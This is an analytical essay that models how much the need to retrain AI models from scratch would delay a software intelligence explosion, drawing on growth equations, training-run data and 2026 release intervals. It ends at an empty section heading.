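# How much does retraining slow a software intelligence explosion?

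## The feedback loop and the retraining objection

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven improvements in AI software make progress faster and faster without more hardware. AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and the improved systems then do that research faster, in a repeating loop. The idea builds on a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". AI systems already do some AI research and development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of this work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within half a year. The loop would be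 complete at full automation, when AI systems can do every task in AI research and development.

One objection is that retraining takes time. Developers train each new generation of frontier models from scratch, which can take three months or more. If every cycle of the feedback loop includes a wait that long, progress may never become very fast, however good the automated researchers are.

Tom Davidson gives the most direct answer so far in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a short note from the research organisation Forethought. He concludes that retraining would slow the loop but would not stop progress from accelerating. He estimates that acceleration would take about 20% longer if developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, and roughly three times as long if automation comes suddenly, while a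 run still takes 100 days. He also thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months, unless runs have become much shorter before it begins or large gains come from improvements that need no new run. He describes these conclusions as rough and tentative. Eighteen months later, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, wrote that they still lacked direct evidence on how far training runs could hold progress back. The available answers therefore come from models, and their reliability depends on the models' inputs.

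### What a training run does

Current AI models are neural networks. A network's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network performs well. Training from scratch starts from random weights instead of an existing model's. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), divide training into two phases. In pretraining, a model acquires most of its capabilities; a language model does so by learning to imitate internet text. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, and steers the model into a role or sharpens particular skills. Eth and Davidson noted that fine-tuning was already becoming longer and more important for capabilities.

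Developers can make some improvements, called post-training enhancements, to a model they have already trained. These include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), better tools and better prompting. A new network design or a better pretraining method does not improve existing models, so developers have to train a new model to benefit from it.

Estimates of software progress are based on two kinds of efficiency. Training efficiency doubles when training a model to a given level of capability takes half as much computation. Running efficiency, which most papers call inference efficiency, doubles when operating a trained model takes half as much computation, so the same chips can run twice as many copies.

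Effective training compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a developer uses as much computation as last year but has algorithms ten times as efficient, its effective training compute grows tenfold, and it gets a model as capable as one trained with last year's algorithms and ten times the computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that software progress increases effective training compute around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A good part of that increase comes from better data, so the word "algorithms" is used loosely here.

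### Fizzle and explosion

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration, because the easy discoveries tend to come first. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report illustrates this with one AI researcher that runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double running efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the one after that needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

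Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. After the initial 2 papers, the next doubling needs 3, which two researchers finish in 1.5 months. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so the infinite series (2 months, 1.5, 1.125 and so on) adds up to 8 months. The dividing line is where the work per doubling doubles each time. There, workforce growth exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

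Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the 8-month case, is called singular growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone in the field expects the infinity to occur. Something the model omits, such as a physical limit, must take over before that date. Such a model can still describe a large range of capabilities accurately before it breaks down.

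### The growth equation

The standard model replaces papers with continuous quantities. It takes its form from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much adding parallel research effort speeds up progress; a value below 1 means researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

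Before full automation, E depends on how many people a company can hire. Afterwards it depends on the software itself, and the usual assumption is that E is proportional to A. If A stands for running efficiency, the proportionality is exact, since twice the efficiency gives twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A stands for training efficiency, the gain comes as more capable researchers, and E depends on how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a linear relation but concede that this is questionable. Gains in running efficiency can often be applied to an existing model, whereas gains in pretraining need a new one, so the retraining objection applies least to the kind of progress for which the proportionality assumption is best supported.

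Writing E = kA, with k a constant, and substituting gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and dividing by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if it is smaller.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The link is easiest to see when λ = 1. The original equation then integrates to A^β = β × (cumulative effort), leaving aside the starting level, so that A grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, which is r. For other values of λ the same reading holds as long as effort grows at a steady rate. An r above 1 produces accelerating growth after full automation and an r below 1 produces a slowdown, the threshold that also appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

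The other number, N, is how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. One doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so

N = 1/(λ−β)

and each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. When λ = 1, β equals 1/r, and the formula becomes N = 1/(1 − 1/r) = r/(r−1). An r of 1.5 therefore means N = 3. The table gives other values for λ = 1. The last column adds up the infinite series of doublings, on the assumption that the first takes one month.

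| r | N | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 94% | 16.4 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 87% | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 79% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 63% | 2.7 |

Small differences in r matter most just above 1. Davidson's central guess in the Forethought note is that N is about 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. With λ = 1, N values of 2, 5 and 10 correspond to r values of 2, 1.25 and 1.11. These aren't directly comparable with Ord's values, because he uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His threshold for acceleration is also 1, but an r of 1.5 here is about 1.33 in his notation.

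### From the equation to a date

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so N is about 2.6 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the pace to rise tenfold, software must double log2(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency doubles now, and round up to nine doublings:

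4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Extending the same series to infinity adds only about two months.

The result depends heavily on the length of the first doubling, because every date in the series scales with it. The 4.5-month figure is the pace of a field in which people still do much of the work. Eth and Davidson suggest in the Forethought report that full automation could cut the doubling time to a month or two, since millions of automated researchers would join the effort at once. With a first doubling of one month, the equation gives a tenfold acceleration in under four months instead of 17. A three-month training run would take up most of that shorter period, but only a modest part of the 17 months.

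The value of λ is also a weak point. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, but economists normally assume λ is at most 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who made the estimates, acknowledge in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. Their data can't determine the two exponents separately, and they hope the ratio between them is more reliable. But N depends on the difference between them. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays at 1.39, N rises from 2.6 to 3.6, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. A forecaster who takes r from one paper and N from another can introduce an error of that size without noticing.

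### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress would slow down and there would be no explosion for retraining to delay.

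Ho and Whitfill obtained these figures by comparing the growth of software efficiency in each field with the growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. It is a poor proxy, because a count of papers on language processing misses, for instance, the computer vision research that language models owe a good deal to. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI alone. In continuous annual rates, its spending on compute grew at about 1.3 and its staff at about 0.85, while training efficiency in the field grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew at about 1.15, and r is just under 1. But if software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, the same calculation gives an r of about 2, which is enough to change the forecast from a slow fizzle to a fast explosion.

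The published estimates may be too high. They come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on that growth. Some innovations help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10^15 computing operations and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. Such gains would be harder to achieve on a fixed stock of chips, and a shortage of compute for experiments could lower r further.

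There are also reasons to think r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out post-training enhancements. If academic research counts as an input, total research effort has probably grown more slowly than AI companies' effort, so the same progress implies a higher r. Chan and colleagues add that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would add more to research effort than the linear assumption allows. None of these corrections can be estimated reliably, so it seems better to forecast with a range of r than to adjust one central value.

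Another problem is that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish, and that some discoveries have to follow others. A long training run is the clearest example of such a wait.

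### The objection

The retraining objection, as Eth and Davidson state it in the Forethought report, assumes that each generation of AI systems can create successors only so much more intelligent than itself, and that each generation must go through a lengthy training process. Together, these conditions would limit how fast software could improve. If no generation could improve on its parent by more than two software doublings, and each took three months to train, software could double at most eight times a year, whatever the value of r. The objection is weaker without the limit on improvement per generation, because later generations could make up for the wait with larger improvements. Chan and colleagues nevertheless count long training runs as a possible limit on the rate of progress even if the gap between generations grows.

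Eth and Davidson reply that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Some progress doesn't require a long training run, and developers can use gains in training efficiency to shorten runs as well as to improve models. In their example, runs start at two months and training efficiency improves 30-fold. The developer uses a factor of 3 to cut the run to a third of its length and the remaining factor of 10 to make the system larger. They also point out that run length is partly a choice. When progress is fast, developers have good reason to finish sooner, because a model that trains for months is likely to be out of date by the time it is ready. Still, they consider the question open, because the methods that avoid long runs might not sustain progress for long, and shortening every run might use up too much of the efficiency gain.

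The growth equation cannot settle this dispute because it contains no delay. Research effort at each moment depends on software quality at that same moment, so a better training method speeds up research as soon as it is found. In his Forethought note, Davidson says that new algorithms also take effect instantly in the version without retraining. He considers this appropriate for better prompting, better use of tools, gains in running efficiency and perhaps fine-tuning, but it poorly describes a new pretraining method.

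Continuous equations often work well for processes that happen in steps, if the steps are short. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback grows in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, and for most purposes nobody needs to model them. In AI research the steps may last months or years. The equation leaves out this generation time, which runs from the deployment of one AI system to the deployment of the better one it helped to build, and includes the training run as one part.

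The omission matters more the faster software improves in the equation. In the calibration by Chan and colleagues, the nine doublings take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. From the third onwards, each is shorter than a three-month training run. The last four together take a little over three months, so a model that entered training in month 14 would come out around month 17. By then, software in the equation is sixteen times better than the software used to train that model. In the equation, all of this gain is already speeding up research, but if every improvement needed a new training run, none of it would yet have reached a working model.

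## Measuring how long a generation takes

The three months in that comparison cover only the training run, so a full generation takes longer. The interval between public releases is an unreliable measure of generation time because developers work on several models at once. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models every two or three months, which is no longer than a single training run takes.

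### The stages of a generation

When a human or AI researcher thinks of a better way to pretrain a model, the idea has to pass through five stages before it improves the AIs that do research. In the research stage, the developer tries the idea in small experiments and combines it with others into a recipe for the next large model. The developer then pretrains the model using that recipe, trains it further with reinforcement learning, and tests it for failures and dangerous abilities. In the final stage, internal deployment, the model starts to do AI research inside the company.

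For any one model the stages are mostly serial, but a developer can overlap the stages of different models.

| Stage | What the model has to wait for | What the developer can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Results of small experiments | Train and test earlier models |
| Pretraining | A settled recipe | Research the next recipe; prepare tasks for reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Pretrained weights | Start pretraining the next model |
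| Testing | A nearly finished model | Continue research and other training |
| Internal deployment | Enough testing to trust the model with research | Prepare a public release |

An idea about reinforcement learning can join at that stage and skip the pretraining run.

In his Forethought note, Davidson treats research and retraining as serial steps, though he says that in reality they overlap. In March 2025 he put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. If the steps were serial, a three-month training run would leave 9 to 21 months for research. That range doesn't measure the delay before an idea is used, because research continues during a run, and an idea found just before a run starts is used much sooner than one found just after.

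Companies use the relevant systems internally before releasing them, as Chan and colleagues point out, so public release is not part of the loop. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a clear case at Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-reports like these are a poor measure of productivity, but they show that staff were already using the model for research.

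A model's public release can come months after its preview. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and released it 12 weeks later, then previewed o3, another reasoning model, in December and released it almost 17 weeks later. Measuring a generation up to its public release would include those weeks, even if the model was already helping with research.

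### Why frequent releases don't mean short generations

The time between model releases can be shorter than a generation, because a developer may have several models in progress at once. The generation time depends on how long each model takes to develop. Similarly, a family may have a child every two years, but it takes about 25 years before those children have children of their own.

Suppose a developer trains one model at a time, for three months each, and starts the next run as soon as the last one ends. A new pretraining idea that arrives at a random time waits an average of 1.5 months for the next run to start and three months for it to finish, a total of 4.5 months. If the developer instead starts a run every month and keeps three going at once, the average wait for a start falls to half a month and the total to 3.5 months. Models come out three times as often, but the time from idea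 to trained model falls by only 22%. Even with a new run every day, it would still take three months, plus the time for reinforcement learning and testing.

Staggering also has a drawback when the stock of chips is fixed, which is the relevant case for a software intelligence explosion. If three three-month runs share the chips equally, each model gets a third of the computation it would get from a three-month run on all of them. The developer could give each model the same reduced amount by doing three one-month runs in a row on all the chips. Releases would be just as frequent, but the average trip would take 1.5 months instead of 3.5. If the work can spread over that many chips, shortening runs is a much better way to speed up the loop than staggering them.

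### How long runs take

The best public data come from Epoch AI, which lists training times for notable models since 2010. The table includes some of the larger language models and one smaller, more recent one.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time (days) | Computing operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
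| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training computation rose about 17-fold while run length stayed at around three months. The increase came from more and better chips. EXAONE 4.0 took longer than any of the others but used less than 1% of Grok 3's computation, so it probably ran on a small cluster. The two longest runs on Epoch AI's list trained game-playing systems, OpenAI Five (296 days) and DreamerV3 (272 days). The longest run for a language model was 180 days, for Falcon-180B in 2023.

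There is little to add for 2026. Even Chan and colleagues take their figure for run length from a July 2025 analysis, *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, by Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI. The analysis covers 38 language models, each among the five largest by training computation when it was released. Emberson and Edelman fitted a trend to the logarithm of training time and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. They also calculated that runs longer than 8.6 months make no economic sense, and the next part of this section derives the reasons. The trend reaches that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

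The central date of May 2027 may be too early, at least for the very largest models. Working back from it at 1.4 times a year gives a trend run length of about 4.6 months in mid-2025, well above Grok 3's three-month run. Starting from Grok 3's run length, growth at the same rate would not reach the limit until spring 2028. Most of the lengthening in the table also happened before 2023. Epoch AI finds growth of only 1.2 times a year across all notable models since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from existing ones.

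A baseline of 90 to 100 days for a large run therefore seems reasonable, though it rests on models from 2023 to early 2025. Epoch AI's list gives one training time per model and doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, which has probably grown as a share of the total since then.

### Release intervals in 2026

Anthropic's system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed in late September, about six weeks before Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by 17 November, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the newest models. The intervals are roughly three months and two months.

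OpenAI released models about as often. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July (*GPT-5.6*, 2026), published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Releases with a new whole version number were much further apart. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) appeared on 7 August 2025, about 13 months before GPT-6. That gap is close to Davidson's one to two years.

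The relevant interval depends on which of these models were built on a new pretrained model, and version numbers don't show this. The Mythos generation is the best candidate for one. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that Anthropic scaled up or improved pretraining for Mythos and groups it with an OpenAI model called Spud. Anthropic attributes the jump in capability to human research and has not made the details public. It is unclear whether Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were built on new pretrained models, so none of their intervals can safely be counted as a full generation.

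METR's findings on Anthropic's internal models raise the same problem. Three unreleased models finished training one or two months apart, in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. If each began from scratch and took three months, the last started in June or July, when the July model was barely finished. The July model could then have helped with later stages of its successor's training but hardly with its pretraining recipe. If all three shared one pretrained model, the dates measure only the time between rounds of reinforcement learning. METR had access to data on both kinds of training, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

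Estimating the length of a whole generation therefore means adding up its stages, and only one of them has good data. Suppose an idea needs a month of experiments, waits 1.5 months for the next training run, spends three months in pretraining, and then needs two months of reinforcement learning and testing, for a total of 7.5 months. The time for reinforcement learning and testing is a guess, and the time for experiments is a weaker guess, because there is little public evidence even on how much compute research takes. Epoch AI compared what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on final training runs with their total spending on research and development compute. Companies that can learn from leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fitted that expectation, but Z.ai's did not.

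### The best length for a run

A developer that wants the best possible model by a given date has to choose when to start training. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but it commits the developer to older algorithms and perhaps to older or fewer chips. *The longest training run*, an Epoch AI analysis by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), expresses this tradeoff as a formula.

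Let g be the combined growth rate of algorithms and compute, and suppose that the developer can't change either after the start. By the deadline, the run's effective training compute is proportional to

(T − S) × e^(gS)

The first factor is the length of the run and the second is the quality of what the developer starts with. Differentiating with respect to S gives

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

This is positive as long as the remaining time is longer than 1/g, so waiting helps, and negative once it is shorter. The best run length is therefore

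T − S = 1/g

Considering a single day's delay gives the same result. If a 100-day run starts one day later and the deadline stays the same, it loses 1% of its training time. The delay is worthwhile if efficiency grows by more than 1% a day.

When efficiency doubles every D months, g is ln(2)/D and the best run length is about 1.44 × D. If efficiency doubles every six months, g is 0.1155 a month and the best run takes 8.7 months. If it doubles every month, g is 0.693 a month and the best run takes 1.4 months. Whatever the doubling time, efficiency improves by a factor of e, about 2.7, during the best run, so the model is about 1.44 doublings behind the latest methods when it finishes training. Faster progress shortens this lag in calendar time.

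Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to shorten training runs, and how strong a reason depends on how long their runs already are. A run that is x times the best length yields a fraction x × e^(1−x) of the maximum effective training compute. If a developer kept to 8.7-month runs after efficiency began to double monthly, x would be 6 and each run would yield only 4% of what a 1.4-month run could by the same date. A three-month run would still yield 71%. That loss is half a doubling, or about two weeks of progress at that pace, so by this measure alone a developer has only a mild reason to shorten runs from three months to six weeks.

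Sevilla and colleagues worked out the best length for several combinations of trends:

| What improves | Combined growth rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and software | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips joining during the run | (no single rate) | 10.2 months |

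They added the last case in May 2026. If a developer can add chips to a run in progress, it has no reason to wait for a larger budget, because money that arrives later can still buy chips for the same run. With only hardware and budgets considered, the best run length returns to 3.6 years. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, since the training recipe is more or less fixed at the start.

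Sevilla and colleagues consider the growth rate of software the biggest uncertainty. Their figure comes from a 44-fold gain over seven years in computer vision, and they already suspected that it was too low. Emberson and Edelman used threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. Together these give a growth rate of ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40 a year, which limits training runs to 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. With Epoch AI's more recent guess of tenfold a year for software, the limit would be 4.6 months, about where Emberson and Edelman's trend in run length already stood in mid-2025. Runs may therefore stop getting longer because the limit falls to their current length. METR's findings also suggest that software progress has sped up. Zvi reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and is confident that faster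 growth in training compute was not the cause.

In a software intelligence explosion, the chips are fixed, so only the algorithms contribute to g. The best length for a training run is then 10.9 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and 5.2 months if they improve tenfold. If g is rising, the best length depends on its value at the start of the run, because the run can't include later improvements.

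### What the formula leaves out

Developers don't seem to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a product of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tested the 2022 analysis on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the limits, 5.4 months at the time. But the average run used chips that were 2.5 years out of date and gave up about half the possible performance per dollar. Longer runs also did not use worse hardware, as they should if developers were trading hardware quality against run length. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress was too hard to predict to plan around. In a comment on the test, an Epoch AI researcher accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but he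 still expected a ceiling of about a year to hold. The formula is therefore better supported as a ceiling than as a prediction of what developers do.

Several of the formula's omissions suggest that the best run length is shorter than 1/g. The formula gives chips no value before the run starts, but a developer with a fixed stock can use them for experiments or for another model while it waits. It also fixes the deadline, so it leaves out the benefit of finishing early. That benefit is large in the feedback loop, because a model that arrives a month sooner does an extra month of research. The formula also omits breakdowns. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of its OPT model, whose developers could not train on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. They add that uncertainty about future progress is a reason to avoid long commitments.

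The formula puts no physical limit on how much a training run can be shortened. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would have a developer rent an enormous number of chips on the last day and train the whole model at once, but training doesn't spread over chips that well. The formula also assumes that developers start from scratch with a recipe they can't change. EleutherAI's members said that researchers sometimes switch to a new method partway through, which lengthens the run but makes its result less out of date. A reader's comment on *The longest training run* adds that long runs create a strong incentive to build on existing models.

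The rule applies only to the pretraining run, and this limitation matters more as runs get shorter. If reinforcement learning and testing take two months however fast algorithms improve, they make up less than a fifth of the time from the start of pretraining to deployment when pretraining takes 8.7 months, but nearly 60% when it takes 1.4 months. Cutting pretraining time sixfold would then make the whole period only about three times shorter, from 10.7 months to 3.4.

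## Adding a retraining step to the growth model

A developer can use more efficient algorithms to shorten its next training run or to make the next model more capable, but it can't use the same gain for both. In his Forethought note, Davidson models this tradeoff by changing the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. He argues that if this takes N doublings without retraining, it takes N + 1 with retraining.

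### Why N becomes N + 1

In the growth equation, the loop is a single step in which AI systems improve the software and immediately become better researchers. The pace doubles when that step takes half as long, which requires N software doublings. Davidson adds retraining as a separate step that begins when the research ends. The pace then doubles only if both steps take half as long.

Suppose N is 5, and each loop takes 12 months of research and 3 months of training. The developer uses five software doublings to make its models more capable, which cuts research to 6 months. Training still takes 3 months, so the loop shortens from 15 months to 9, and the pace rises by only two-thirds.

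Five doublings of efficiency go into capability, and a sixth makes up the difference by shortening the training run. On a fixed stock of chips, the amount of computation is proportional to run length, so when efficiency doubles, the developer can halve the run and still reach the same effective training compute. It gets an equally capable model in 1.5 months, and the whole process takes 7.5 months, half of the original 15.

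Davidson's median therefore rises from five to six. Since N + 1 is finite whenever N is, progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates with it, but more slowly. For the pace to rise tenfold, software must improve by a factor of 10^N, which is 100,000 when N is 5 and a million when N is 6. The extra factor of ten is used entirely to shorten the training run to a tenth of its length.

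### How much longer the explosion takes

If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before, the whole series adds up to

D / (1 − 2^(−1/N))

The delay follows from replacing N with N + 1 and keeping D the same. The table is based on an assumed first doubling time of one month.

| N without retraining | Months to infinity without retraining | Months to infinity with N + 1 | Increase |
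|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 2.56 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 34% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 10 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |

Davidson's figure of about 20% for his median case is close to the 19% here. The small difference depends on whether the initial growth rate or the length of the first doubling is held fixed. If the initial growth rate is held fixed, the total time is proportional to N, so raising N from 5 to 6 adds exactly 20%.

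In every row, retraining adds about 1.4 months, or 1.4 times the length of the first doubling. The percentage increase is larger in fast scenarios because the total time is shorter. When N is 5, the developer uses one in six software doublings to shorten training runs. When N is 1, the pace of progress would otherwise double with every software doubling, so training runs must shorten just as often, and the developer uses half of all doublings for this.

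The row for 2.56 uses the value of N from Chan and colleagues' calibration. With N + 1, their tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. Their calibration therefore gives a shorter explosion than Davidson's median does, but a larger percentage delay.

The N + 1 rule changes how quickly the pace rises but not the initial pace, so D must already include the time spent on retraining. A doubling time measured from successive trained models includes it, at least roughly, but one that counts only research time doesn't. In the example above, the 3-month run makes the initial 12-month trip 25% longer. Combined with the 19% from the change in N, this makes the whole explosion about 48% longer.

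Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) uses the N + 1 rule in a simulation that samples many values for the uncertain inputs. Retraining made almost no difference. The chance of ten years of AI progress within one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The paper treats training time as part of the initial pace, so only the change in N could affect the result. It also applies the rule in reverse when progress slows. Developers can then use longer training runs, which makes the slowdown more gradual. In the paper's median case, progress speeds up at first and later slows, so retraining hinders progress early on and helps it later.

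### The cost of a faster run

The N + 1 rule leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the growth equation includes through β. When an improvement makes the automated researchers more capable, the extra research effort helps offset this difficulty. If the developer instead uses the improvement to shorten training, later research still becomes harder, but the researchers are no better. Davidson counts the doubling used to shorten training, but not its effect on the difficulty of later research.

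The effect can be large. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, N is 5. Five doublings that go into capability multiply research effort by 32 and the difficulty of finding improvements by 16, so software improves twice as fast. A sixth doubling that goes into halving the length of the training run raises the difficulty by another factor of 1.74 and leaves effort unchanged, so software then improves only 1.15 times as fast as at the start.

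A small change to the rule includes this cost. If all n software doublings went into capability, the pace would double n/N times. Halving the run means giving up one doubling of research effort, which lowers the pace by a factor of 2^λ. For the pace to double overall,

n/N − λ = 1, so n = N × (1 + λ)

This equals N + 1 only when β is zero, which would mean ideas never became harder to find. It is larger in all other cases where progress accelerates. The next table compares the results for three sets of inputs.

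| Inputs | N | N + 1 | Delay with N + 1 | N × (1 + λ) | Delay with N × (1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3, β = 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 19% | 6.5 | 28% |
| λ = 1, β = 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 19% | 10 | 93% |
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (Chan and colleagues) | 2.56 | 3.56 | 34% | 6.2 | 122% |

The value of λ now matters much more than N. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a median of 0.3, partly because it attributes only half of software progress to cognitive labour and the rest to compute for experiments. At that value, Davidson's estimate needs only a modest increase. At λ = 1, the explosion takes nearly twice as long. The 122% in the last row depends on an unrealistically high λ of 1.40. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same reduces the delay to about 91%.

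The correction also leaves much less reason to expect retraining to delay fast scenarios by a larger percentage. If the initial growth rate is held constant, the explosion takes 1 + λ times as long for any value of N. In Davidson's spreadsheet simulations, the percentage delay also hardly varies with N.

### Converting efficiency into speed

Davidson assumes that halving the length of a training run uses up exactly one software doubling. Whether this is right depends on how a doubling is defined. In his estimate that N is roughly 5, software has doubled when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Halving a training run uses up a doubling of training efficiency, which is a different unit.

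*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that using a twofold gain in training efficiency to make a more capable model is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and the paper gives more weight to the experiments. Shortening the run would therefore use up about two software doublings instead of one. By Davidson's simple count, N would rise from 5 to 7, and the delay from 19% to 37%.

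The developer gets some of this back, because an equally capable model that needs half as much computation to train may also need less to run. If the gain comes from making the model smaller, the paper's reasoning implies that the model shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. The same chips can then run 1.4 times as many copies, which is half a doubling. The net loss is 1.5 doublings of research effort for each halving of the run. With the effect of harder research included and λ at 0.3, N rises from 5 to 5 × (1 + 1.5 × 0.3), or about 7.3, and the delay is 42%.

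Under Chan and colleagues' simpler assumption, doubling training efficiency is worth only one doubling of research effort. If the faster run still yields a smaller model, the net loss is half a doubling, N rises to 5.75, and the delay is only 14%. Some gains, such as methods that need less training data but leave the model the same size, would shorten the run without reducing the compute needed to use the model.

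For N = 5 and λ = 0.3, the plausible range is therefore roughly 14% to 42%, and Davidson's 19% is towards the lower end. Higher values of λ raise the whole range. Anyone using the rule should first check whether their N refers to training efficiency or to the equivalent number of copies, because the two differ by about a factor of two.

### Overlapping research and training

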